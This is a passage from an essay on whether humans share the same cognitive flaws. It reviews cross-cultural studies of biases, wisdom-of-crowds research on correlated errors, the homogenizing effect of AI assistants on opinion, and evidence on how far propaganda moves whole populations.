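Learning can also make people more alike. Gillian Brown and her colleagues explain that theories of cultural evolution usually describe everyone as following a few general rules, such as copying the majority or copying successful people. Two societies that follow the same rule can end up with different beliefs, because people copy others in their own society. If the two societies come into contact, the same rule could spread one mistake through both.

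### Shared parts and different settings

The objections are compatible with a weaker version of premise 1. Most people probably have most of the same evolved parts, but the settings of those parts differ from person to person. A *setting* is anything adjustable about a part, such as how easily it activates or how strongly it responds.

Tooby and Cosmides suppose that everyone has a mechanism for learning to fear snakes, partly by seeing that other people are afraid. One person may develop a phobia after a single fright, while another sees the same thing and stays calm. In their view, both people have the mechanism, but it takes more to trigger it in the second.

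Some of the variation in settings is genetic noise, and some comes from experience. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that violent treatment in childhood may lower the threshold for aggression, because such treatment was once a sign that the child would need to fight. A mechanism can also respond to a person's other traits. If everyone followed the same rule, to be aggressive when aggression was likely to work, stronger people would be more aggressive.

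People may also differ in how much experience shapes them. Brigandt describes a theory by Bruce Ellis and Thomas Boyce that some children turn out much the same in most surroundings, like dandelions, while others, like orchids, do unusually badly in harsh surroundings and unusually well in supportive ones.

This view can explain too much, because a defender of the shared design can attribute any failure to respond to a very high threshold. Gillian Brown and her colleagues complain that evolutionary psychologists have often assumed that mechanisms are universal and seldom tested that assumption. Some of them worry that no pattern of variation could count against such a mechanism. They ask for predictions about how responses should be distributed and how much different distributions should overlap. For example, if only thresholds vary, stronger inputs should affect steadily more people. A group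 that still did not respond as the input grew stronger would suggest that its members lack part of the mechanism.

### Pushing people past a threshold

Suppose a caller tells people that their grandson is in jail and needs money at once. Anyone frightened enough pays without checking. Everyone has the same fear mechanism, but people differ in how frightening a story must be before they pay. If we score stories by how frightening they are, these thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

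A story with a strength of 50 would defeat half of the people who heard it. A strength of 60 would defeat 84%, 70 would defeat 98%, and 80 all but about one in 740. Different settings therefore protect many people against weak stories but few against strong ones. Missing parts would protect fewer people, but that protection would hold however strong the story was. If 2% of people could not feel fear at all, no story that worked only through fear could defeat more than 98%.

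A shared design doesn't determine the error correlation, ρ, which can vary widely even when people have the same fear mechanism. Suppose the strength of the caller's stories follows a bell curve with the same mean as people's thresholds, 50. If the stories vary as widely as the thresholds, the share of people affected is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and ρ is one third. If the stories vary three times as widely, ρ is 0.71, and if they vary a third as widely, it is 0.06.

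A stronger story isn't always more effective, because it may make people suspicious. Suppose everyone also has a mechanism for disbelief, with thresholds that average 70, vary as much as the fear thresholds and are independent of them. The caller needs a story that is frightening enough to make someone pay but not so extreme that they hang up. A story of strength 60 works best, but it fools only 71% of people. The rest are too calm or too suspicious to fall for it, although they have the same two mechanisms as the victims.

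Much of this protection disappears if the caller can adjust the story to each listener. He can then succeed with the 92% of people who are frightened by a weaker story than it takes to make them suspicious. He might also try pity on those who are hard to frighten. Differences in settings therefore protect people better against one message sent to everybody than against a persuader who knows his listener.

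Exact copies of one person would not have even that defence, because their settings would be identical.

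## Which biases appear everywhere, and in whom

Premise 2 says that a shared design brings shared flaws. Psychologists can test part of this by setting people the same problems in many countries, and several well-known biases have turned up in every country where they looked. But in each of those countries many people, often the majority, did not show the bias. (Researchers have also compared obedience, conformity and belief in misinformation across borders, but those are responses to other people, and the problems here are ones that people solve alone.)

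### Money now or money later

Suppose a man can have $500 today or $550 in a year, and he takes the $500. When he can have $500 in one year or $550 in two, he waits for the $550. Both times he is choosing whether to wait an extra year for an extra $50, so his choices conflict. Psychologists call this *present bias*, and a shop can exploit it by advertising "nothing to pay until next year".

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, looked for present bias and four related anomalies in 13,629 people from 61 countries, which together hold about 76% of the world's population. They used 40 languages and scaled the sums to local incomes. The other four anomalies were:

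- *Gain–loss asymmetry*: someone takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. Delay matters to him when he is receiving money and not when he is paying it.
- *Absolute magnitude*: someone won't wait a year to get $550 instead of $500, but will wait to get $5,500 instead of $5,000.
- *Delay–speedup asymmetry*: someone won't wait a year for an extra $50, but won't give up $50 to skip the wait either.
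- *Subadditivity*: someone marks down delayed money more steeply over two separate years than over the same two years taken together.

All five anomalies appeared in every country. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, found in 40.1% of participants, while 13.8% showed absolute magnitude and 10.7% showed subadditivity. Overall, 54% of participants showed at least one anomaly, 33% showed more than one, and only 2% showed four.

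A person's country accounted for only 2% to 8% of the variation in which anomalies they showed, depending on the anomaly. Countries differed more in impatience itself, with average scores ranging from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina on a scale of 0 to 19. Still, differences between countries accounted for no more than 20% of the variation in impatience.

A bias can easily appear in every country even if few people have it. The median country in this survey had 209 participants. If only one person in twenty had a bias, a sample of that size would include no one with it about once in 45,000 tries, so the bias would almost certainly appear in all 61 countries. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues are careful to call the pattern "globalizable (though not universal)", using "universal" to mean present in all individuals at all times.

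The rates could overstate or understate how biased people are. Someone who answers two either-or questions by tossing a coin will show a given reversal a quarter of the time, so careless answers may have produced some of the anomalies, even though the researchers excluded almost half of the 25,877 responses they collected. Conversely, someone who always takes the earlier payment never reverses their choice, so they show no present bias however impatient they are. In countries with high inflation, people were more impatient but showed fewer of most anomalies. Taking the money now is also sensible when prices are rising fast, so a choice that is a mistake in one country could be reasonable in another.

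### Gambles

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory*, an account of how people choose between risks. They found that most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. According to *expected utility theory*, the standard economic theory of consistent choice, anyone who chooses the 3,000 in one pair should choose it in the other.

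Kahneman and Tversky questioned students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Thirteen comparisons between questions, like the one above, had revealed inconsistent preferences in 1979. Twelve did so again in the combined data, and ten did so in every country, though most effects were smaller than the originals. The three that did not hold in every country all concerned the *reflection effect*, a tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. One of these held in only 16% of the countries.

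The results for individuals were much less uniform. In the average comparison, 47% of people made the pair of choices that prospect theory predicts and expected utility theory forbids. Another 44% chose in a way that fits both theories, and 9% fitted neither. So one of these paradoxes can appear in the totals for 19 countries even though about half the people don't show it. The most common number of paradoxes per person was five out of 13. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues also discuss a study by Millroth and colleagues, who tested nine paradoxes in a single country and found that the most common number was two and that nobody showed all nine.

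Some participants had already heard of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. They were slightly less likely than other participants to show the paradox in two of the 13 comparisons, and no less likely in the other 11.

In these tests, people read the odds before they chose. Outside the laboratory, they usually have to learn from experience which options are better, and that seems to involve a different bias. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of choice in 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States.

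Participants first learned about eight symbols, which always appeared in the same four pairs. A win earned 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. In each pair, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. The researchers then rearranged the pairs and stopped telling people what they had won. One new pair set a symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points (worth 2.5 on average) against one with a 75% chance of 1 point (worth 0.75). People picked the better symbol only 33% of the time. They apparently remembered that the other symbol had been the better choice in its old pair, but not how few points it earned.

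This happened in all 11 countries. When the researchers described the same two gambles in numbers, people picked the better one about 60% of the time, though the rate varied by country. Willingness to give up a sure point for a chance at ten also varied. The bias in learned choices therefore looks more like a shared feature of human cognition, especially since experiments have found that other species also judge rewards relative to the range on offer.

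With only about 51 people per country, though, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between countries. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, a 2023 preprint, called the bias a "hardcoded" feature of human cognition. The published version says only that the bias is consistently present across countries, which is all the data support. Individuals also varied a lot. The standard deviation of people's scores on the crucial pair was 0.3, almost as large as the average of 0.33.

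### Biases that turn up nowhere

Some well-known biases may barely exist in any country. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, using nearly identical materials apart from translation. Half of the findings clearly held up.

One experiment that failed to replicate had found that people expected a new phone to sell better in their region when it was called P97 than when it was called P17, as if the higher number had raised their estimates. In the replication, people estimated the region's share of sales at 49.9% on average for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17. A marketer using this trick would gain almost nothing anywhere. (A false "was $200" on a price tag is a different trick, because the shopper has a reason to think the number is relevant.) A list of human biases copied from textbooks would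 therefore include some effects that did not replicate.

The findings that did hold up were similar almost everywhere. Klein and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much results depended on the effect under study and on the sample of people. The figure was 0.782 for the effect and 0.004 for the sample.

The largest effect in *Many Labs 2* was *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer people's attitudes from behaviour that circumstances forced on them. Participants read a student's essay about the death penalty, learned that the student had been assigned a side, and guessed the student's own opinion on a 15-point scale. The average guess was 11.0 for students assigned to argue in favour and 4.5 for those assigned to argue against. A small earlier experiment had found a far wider gap among Americans (2.47 standard deviations) than among Japanese (0.74). In *Many Labs 2*, the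 gap was 1.81 standard deviations in the more Western and developed countries and 1.84 in the rest.

Even this bias probably didn't affect everyone. If the guesses followed a bell curve, between 16% and 21% of participants placed the student at the midpoint of the scale or on the opposite side. The other guesses weren't all mistakes, since people inferred more from essays they found persuasive, which is reasonable if students argue better for what they believe.

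Many of the other experiments can't show how many people have a bias, because each participant saw only one version of the problem. In one, people imagined buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and could save a fixed sum on one of them by going to another branch of the shop. When the saving was on the cheap item, 49% said they would go, compared with 32% when it was on the expensive item, although the money and the journey were the same. If everyone saw both versions, between 17% and 49% would make the trip for the cheap item but not for the expensive one. The data don't show where in that range the true figure lies, or which people it includes.

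### People the surveys miss

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that their field had studied an unusual group of people and treated them as typical. Most participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They cited one count in which countries with 12% of the world's population had supplied 96% of the people in psychological studies.

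Their best-known example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line that ends in arrow tails looks longer than an equally long line that ends in arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits measured the illusion in more than a dozen societies. American students saw the lines as equal only when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari saw hardly any difference between equal lines. Segall and his colleagues suggested that people who grow up in rooms with square corners learn to read such angles as signs of depth.

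If so, one society's experience can create a flaw that another society lacks. But Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone dispute this in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025). They point out that some other animals see the illusion, that blind people experience a version of it by touch, and that children born blind see it as soon as surgery gives them sight. None of them had years of looking at square corners to learn from. Amir and Firestone also find faults in how the old field studies collected data. Upbringing probably doesn't create the illusion, though it might still affect how strong it is.

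*Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024), by Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, including Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, shows how alike the participants in *Many Labs 2* were. Thirty-nine per cent of them were in the United States. More than 700 million adults worldwide have never been to school, but the *Many Labs 2* researchers recruited through universities and an online marketplace for small jobs, so even the samples from poorer countries leaned toward educated people who used computers.

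Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured this with a cultural distance score that compares countries' answers to a survey of values. The average participant's distance from the United States was 0.062, less than Germany's 0.069. The most distant countries score around 0.3.

They also simulated the study to see what it could have detected. They gave an imaginary bias a typical strength in the United States and made it weaken with cultural distance, until it vanished in the most distant countries. The comparison Klein and colleagues used to test for cultural differences would have detected this decline only 28% of the time, and only 4% of the time if the bias halved in those countries instead of vanishing. So the similarity across samples in *Many Labs 2* is good evidence about students and internet users in many countries, but weak evidence about everybody else.

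This doesn't show that large differences exist. When the critics reanalysed the data with their own measure of culture, the conclusions hardly changed. But in the American samples, they found that people born abroad responded differently from people born in the US in 12 of the 23 experiments they could check. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a country's average can hide differences among its residents.

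Muthukrishna, Schimmelpfennig and Spicer trace much of the variety in human thought and perception to differences in environment and social norms in *The Moderating Role of Culture in the Generalizability of Psychological Phenomena*. But David Lacko and colleagues found no clear divide when they tested almost a thousand people in 11 countries on the popular theory that Westerners attend to separate parts while East Asians attend to the whole, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that "Western" respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). Filipino and Slovak participants performed similarly.

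A deeper objection is that the standard problems leave out what people reason with. Bennis (2025), in *Culture-bound heuristics*, argues from four case studies that real decisions are often inseparable from local beliefs, values and practices. When researchers remove these to isolate a basic mental process, they may misidentify both the rules of thumb people follow and the errors they make. Suppose a woman's relatives can claim whatever she saves. She may have good reason to spend money as soon as she gets it. Researchers who only asked her to choose between $500 now and $550 later would miss this reason and record her as impatient.

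The method can also miss whole biases. Nearly all of these surveys translated problems that had worked on Western participants. This can show whether a bias known in Boston also exists in Nairobi, but it can't uncover biases in Nairobi that Western researchers haven't noticed. If Chinese psychologists had drawn up the original list, they might have included a preference for prices containing an 8, because the Chinese word for eight sounds like a word for getting rich. That preference would have looked weak or absent in most other countries. The known list therefore probably exaggerates how much of human error everyone shares. Bennis recommends that researchers observe how people in a place make decisions before choosing what to test.

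### Whether some people are biased in general

People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, so psychologists can summarise much of the difference in people's scores with a single general factor. If bias worked the same way, a minority of people would be prone to most biases and another minority to hardly any.

A 27-country survey published in 2023 found little sign that everyone shares the same biases. It covered ten biases that affect financial decisions, eight of which the researchers scored as present or absent. Of those eight, the least common was choosing a smaller sum sooner (28%) and the most common was avoiding gambles with unknown odds (70%). People had 3.23 biases on average, and having one barely predicted having another. Those who had grown up poor and become better off were no less biased than those who had stayed poor.

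The spread in the number of biases per person supports the same conclusion. In the survey, that number had a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation would be about 4 if 40% of people had all eight biases and the rest had none, and about 1.4 if 40% of people had each bias independently of the others.

But a short survey is bad at detecting such links. With only a question or two per bias, a person's answer may depend as much on mood or a misreading as on any lasting tendency. This noise hides correlations according to a simple formula:

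measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other),

where a test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.3 and the true correlation is 0.5, researchers will measure a correlation of only 0.15.

Studies with longer tests are therefore more informative. In *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2015), Predrag Teovanović, Goran Knežević and Lazar Stankov gave 243 students several questions on each of seven biases, including anchoring, overconfidence, hindsight and the *sunk cost effect* (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it). Most of the tests were reasonably reliable, but the correlations between them were still low. The researchers concluded that a single factor of rationality could not account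 for the results.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported in *Individual Differences in Rational Thought* (1998) that students who reasoned well on one problem tended to do better on several others and had higher college entrance test scores. These were mostly problems in logic and statistics, where a student can work out the right answer. In a 2008 paper, they found that many other biases, including anchoring and some framing effects, were about as strong in students with high test scores as in those with low ones. Cleverness seems to help most when people realise that there is something to work out, and anyone who exploits a bias skilfully will avoid alerting them to that.

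Researchers can't yet rule out a weak general factor. In a 2021 review, Vincent Berthet found reliable tests for only about a dozen biases and described the measurement of individual differences in bias as still in its infancy. Most of the evidence also comes from students, who vary less in ability than the general population, so the correlations between biases might well be higher in a more varied sample.

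Twin studies also help check whether the differences between people are real. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so if identical twins are more alike in a bias, genes probably contribute to it. *The Behavioral Genetics of Behavioral Anomalies* (David Cesarini and colleagues, 2012) studied thousands of Swedish twins and attributed roughly 20% to 30% of the variation in several biases to genetic differences. *The Genetics of Investment Biases* (Henrik Cronqvist and Stephan Siegel, 2014) examined Swedish twins' actual investments and estimated that genetic differences explained up to 45% of the variation in mistakes such as holding on to losing shares.

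Chance answers don't run in families, so at least some of the difference between biased and unbiased people in these studies must be lasting. The true genetic share may be higher than the estimates, because noise in a test counts as variation that genes don't explain. This fits the view that people share the same mental mechanisms, which work differently from person to person, partly because of genes.

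### In every population but not in every person

When researchers call a bias universal, they usually mean that it shows up in the average of every population they sampled. That is enough to support a weak version of premise 2, that some people err in the same recognisable ways wherever these tests have been given. It doesn't establish premise 3, which requires inputs that mislead most people at once. In the surveys of choices over time, present bias and related biases each affected a minority. The prospect theory paradoxes affected about half of people on average, and the most widespread biases affected perhaps 70% or 80%.

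Human vulnerability is harder to quantify because biases are only weakly correlated. If eight biases each affected 40% of people, and the same 40% had all of them, the other 60% would be safe from any trick that exploited one. If the biases were independent, only 1.7% of people would have none of them (0.6⁸), so a swindler who tried eight tricks, one for each bias, could catch about 98% of the population. Each trick would still fail on 60% of people, and most victims would have friends or neighbours who had seen through the trick that caught them.

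The six in ten who gave the consistent answer may still have the bias. Most of these surveys tested for a bias with one or two mild questions about imaginary money, and some people may show it only when the prize is bigger or the loss more frightening.

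## How strongly people's errors coincide

Premise 3 is that shared flaws let one input defeat most people at once. Studies of group judgment test this more directly than surveys of biases do, because many people answer the same question and researchers can compare their errors. A group's combined answer should be much better than a typical member's if people mostly err in different ways, but hardly any better if they err in the same way.

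### What averaging removes

In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest at a fair to guess the weight of an ox. The median of nearly 800 guesses was only nine pounds too high, as Mannes, Soll and Larrick recount in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012).

A smaller example shows how this can happen. A jar holds 100 sweets, and two people guess 80 and 140. They are wrong by 20 and 40, but their average, 110, is wrong by only 10, because one guessed too low and the other too high. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) gives the general rule, known as the *diversity prediction theorem*:

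group error = average individual error − diversity.

Errors here are squared, and diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. For the sweets, that gives 100 = 1,000 − 900.

The rule is algebraic, so it holds whether or not a group is accurate. If both people had guessed 30 sweets higher, the diversity would still be 900, but their average would be wrong by 40. Averaging removes the differences between people's errors but leaves the error they share.

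Most people seem to expect less from averaging than this. Mannes, Soll and Larrick described a committee whose five members forecast film attendance with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. When asked how far off the committee's average forecast would be, 67 of 96 people said 30. That would be right only if all five members erred in the same direction every time.

### Juries with correlated votes

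Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. With 101 such jurors, each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Correlation removes most of this benefit. If the jurors' votes have a correlation of 0.2, their effective number is 4.8, so they are equivalent to about five independent jurors, whose majority would be right only 68% of the time. The effective number is not always a reliable guide to how often a majority is right, but a direct calculation gives nearly the same answer here. If the share of jurors who are right varies smoothly from case to case, the majority of even a billion jurors would be right only about 67% of the time.

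The theorem also implies that on a question most people get wrong, a bigger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer, so a large majority isn't always a sign that the answer is right. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine domains and found that the relationship took many forms.

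### Correlations in guesses and forecasts

Published figures for human error correlation vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. (These studies measure how far off a number is instead of marking each answer right or wrong, but the formula for the effective number is the same.)

The 2012 draft by the same three researchers points to a higher figure. They collected 31,700 guesses about temperatures, distances, prices and the like from nearly 1,400 people in laboratory experiments. On average, a group's mean guess was 37% closer to the truth than its typical member's guess. If the correlation between people's errors were 0.1 to 0.3, groups of a few dozen should have gained more than 40%. If the errors followed a bell curve, the actual gain suggests a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5.

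Both figures could be right, because an ordinary correlation isn't affected by an error that everybody makes equally on every question. If people guessed every temperature ten degrees too low, averaging their guesses wouldn't remove the error, and the correlation between their errors wouldn't reflect it. A low correlation therefore doesn't rule out the kind of error that would be most worrying in a monoculture.

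Professional economic forecasts are much more alike. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) studied four leading econometric models' forecasts of US national output growth between 1971 and 1982. For nominal output one quarter ahead, the models' mean squared error was 20.1 on average. Averaging the four forecasts cut this only to 18.2, when it would have fallen to 5.0 if the errors were independent. This implies a correlation of 0.87 between the models' errors. The same calculation for their other forecasts gives correlations between 0.85 and 0.95. At these correlations, averaging the four models reduces error by no more than averaging 1.13 independent models would.

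Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a quarterly survey of US professional forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, using data from 1968 to 2023. Forecasters' errors had an average correlation with one another of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting. Five to ten forecasters provided nearly all the benefit of averaging, and adding an eleventh helped less than 2% as much as adding the second.

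| Judges and task | Error correlation | What ten judges are worth | The most any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in general, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.1–0.3 | 2.7–5.3 | 3.3–10 |
| People guessing quantities in laboratories (inferred) | 0.4–0.5 | 1.8–2.2 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Economists forecasting inflation | 0.58–0.65 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Economists forecasting growth | 0.80–0.84 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
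| Econometric models forecasting output (inferred) | 0.85–0.95 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.1–1.2 |

### Why experts agree

The figures for growth and inflation come from the same survey, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.6 probably depends more on what the economists were forecasting than on how alike their minds are. That a group of them is worth only 1.2 independent minds therefore doesn't by itself show a monoculture.

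Diebold and colleagues suggest that growth forecasters have little reason to disagree because simple rules that project from recent growth are hard to beat. Inflation behaves in more complicated ways, and economists forecast it with a wider variety of models.

Forecasters also face the same surprises. In early 2020 nobody knew how much of the American economy the pandemic would shut down in the next quarter, so nearly every forecaster made a large error in the same direction. People who thought in completely different ways would have made the same error. Because these calculations square the errors, a few such quarters can account for much of the correlation.

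Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, worked out how much agreement to expect from shared information. In their model, an expert looks at several cues, such as test results or market prices, gives each a weight, and adds them up with some random noise. Two experts agree more when they weight the cues similarly, but over most of the range the researchers examined, the strength of the correlations among the cues matters more.

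Suppose one doctor judges patients only by a blood test and another only by a scan. They have no method in common, but if the results of the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, the doctors' judgments will too, apart from noise.

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts, who rated players from statistics without seeing their names. Two of the four groups saw four statistics per player. The average correlation between people's ratings was 0.77 in the group whose statistics correlated at 0.49, and 0.88 in the group whose statistics correlated at 0.74. The groups were tiny, but the model correctly predicted how all four would rank by average correlation.

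Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts' judgments. Judgments can be highly correlated even when errors are independent. Two perfect doctors, for example, would always agree without sharing any errors. We therefore can't convert these figures into an effective number of independent experts without knowing how often the experts were wrong together.

### Bettors who kept choosing the favourite

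Some joint errors are harder to explain by shared information. In American football, bookmakers even out a bet with a *point spread*. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than seven. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and colleagues had fans bet more than $20,000 over a season against spreads that put favourites at a disadvantage. The crowd still chose favourites more often than underdogs.

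People kept betting on favourites even when told that the spreads were unfair to favourites, and this bias grew during the season. Simmons and his colleagues thought that bettors quickly sensed which team would win and then failed to adjust enough for the spread.

This looks more like a flaw in people's thinking, since the bettors had the information they needed to avoid it. But when the researchers asked fans to estimate the point difference between the teams instead of choosing a side against the spread, the crowd's predictions were unbiased. The same kind of crowd could therefore be biased or unbiased about the same game, depending on the question. Someone who controls how a choice is presented could exploit this bias, and someone who knows about it could avoid it by asking for an estimate.

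The experiment doesn't show that the flaw is part of human nature. The bettors were all football fans, and people elsewhere might not have the same intuition about favourites. Not everybody chose the favourite, either; a crowd's choice can be wrong in game after game even when a large minority bets the other way.

### Copying other people's answers

People can also err together because they copy one another. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about geography and crime. The students answered each question five times, and some could see other people's earlier answers before answering again.

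Students who saw others' answers gave more similar guesses and became more confident, but the group's combined answer did not become more accurate. An outsider would have seen a consensus that did not reflect any new knowledge.

According to the diversity prediction theorem, if a group's error stays the same while its diversity falls, the average member's error falls by the same amount. Copying can therefore look like an improvement to each person who does it. It does harm when the consensus is wrong, because fewer people still hold an answer far from it.

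*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people, found that seeing other people's answers sometimes led to herding and made the crowd perform worse.

The urge to copy may be part of the human design, as a defender of premise 3 might reply, but it doesn't determine which mistake people make. The same students might have settled on a different answer if different people had guessed first. If they had answered in separate rooms, they would still have had the urge, but most of the correlation it causes would have disappeared.

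That suggests a way to tell the causes apart. Giving people different information should reduce the correlation caused by shared information, and hiding their answers from one another should reduce the correlation caused by imitation. If errors remain correlated after both changes, a common flaw in people's minds is a likely cause, although a question that is hard for any mind would produce the same result. None of the correlations in the table come from a test like this, so they don't measure how much of a monoculture human minds are.

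The cause of a shared error makes little difference to how dangerous it is, but it affects which remedies would help. Newspapers can report from different sources, and committees can collect members' opinions before discussion, but neither reform would correct a flaw in everyone's mind.

### Advice from the same AI assistant

AI assistants could create both shared information and imitation, because so many people consult the same few models. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews the evidence that this is making people more alike.

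The clearest evidence concerns writing. When language models polish news articles, Reddit posts or personal essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and the author's age, gender, personality or politics becomes harder to predict from them. This is weak evidence that people have come to think more alike, because two people can submit similar prose and still think differently.

In one experiment, people who used ChatGPT for creative tasks produced more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas resembled other participants' ideas more closely. In another, people wrote about social media with an AI assistant designed to be either positive or negative about it. They tended to adopt the assistant's stance in their writing, and their opinions in a later survey shifted the same way. An assistant's slant can therefore spread to its users, at least for a while. Sourati and colleagues say that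 researchers still lack long-term studies of how relying on language models affects people's reasoning.

None of these experiments measured whether people made the same mistakes more often. For illustration, suppose people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, and everyone consults one assistant that is as accurate as they are but makes unrelated errors. Mannes and colleagues report that people who receive advice from another person typically move about 30% of the way towards it. If everyone moved 30% of the way towards the assistant's answer, the average person's squared error would fall by 42%. The correlation would rise from 0.2 to 0.32, and the effective number of independent judgments in a very large crowd would fall from 5 to about 3. The crowd's average would be about as accurate as before, because the gain in each member's accuracy would offset the higher correlation.

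If people moved halfway towards the assistant's answer, the average person's squared error would fall by half, so everyone would have reason to be pleased with the advice. But the correlation between people's errors would reach 0.6, and the squared error of the crowd's average would be 50% higher than if nobody had used the assistant. In this example, the assistant makes the crowd's average less accurate once people move more than a third of the way. That limit would be higher for a more accurate assistant and lower for one that shared people's own errors.

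Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for AI influence on forecasters at Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. It examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict, but they were also moving towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence.

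This is weak evidence that assistants have no effect. For each question, Spiro used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, often only a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He compared it with predictions from later models, which nobody could have consulted at the time. His study also had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Metaculus combines forecasts into a median weighted toward recent ones, so a minority of users could have copied an AI without moving it much.

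Spiro also compared people's and AI models' average errors in five subject areas. The correlation between them was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards, the opposite of what he would expect if people had picked up the models' biases. Five subject areas are too few to rely on, and only 60 of the questions came from the later period. But Spiro plausibly interprets the earlier similarity as a sign that the models learned some of their biases from human writing. If so, someone who asks an AI for a second opinion may hear a mistake that people were already making and become more confident in it.

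## How far propaganda works on everyone

Propaganda is communication meant to make large numbers of people believe or do what suits the sender. It is the closest thing to a historical test of premise 3, that one input can defeat most people at once. The crowds in laboratory studies made their errors by accident, but governments have deliberately searched for messages that would move whole populations, some while controlling every school and radio station.

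Propaganda can give people good reasons to change their minds, as when a leaflet truthfully reports a massacre. A campaign's success therefore doesn't by itself show that it exploited a flaw in people's thinking.

### Three ways to move a population

A government that wants support for a war can try to change what people believe about it, rouse only its existing supporters to enlist, or make opposition look so hopeless that doubters keep quiet. Any of these might draw cheering crowds, but the share of people affected, f, would follow a different pattern in each case.

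Suppose that 40% of people already favour a war and the other 60% oppose it. Propaganda that rouses supporters can mobilise at most that 40%. Persuasion can reach the rest, though it gets harder the further people are from supporting the war. Making dissent look hopeless can change nearly everyone's behaviour without changing anyone's opinion of the war. Suppose also that each opponent would speak out only if they thought at least a third of their neighbours agreed. A broadcast that convinces them that only a tenth agree will silence them all. This effect may end suddenly, since a few open protests could show opponents how numerous they are.

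In a 2015 study of Chinese university students, the political scientist Haifeng Huang found that those who knew more of the government's propaganda were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was stronger and were less willing to take part in dissent. Counting the people who go along with a regime can therefore greatly overstate how many minds it has changed, and keeping quiet isn't a mistake if the regime really is strong.

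### One broadcast, opposite effects

Researchers can't randomly assign people to hear a dictator's radio station, but hills and distance sometimes have a similar effect. One village may receive the signal while a neighbouring village in a valley doesn't. If villages with and without reception are otherwise alike, a consistent difference in how they vote probably comes from the broadcasts.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic government controlled political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear it. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and began broadcasting his own propaganda, and by the election that March the effect of radio had reversed. Later, radio helped the Nazis recruit party members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce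 Jews. Anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but they reduced support for Nazi policies in places with little such history.

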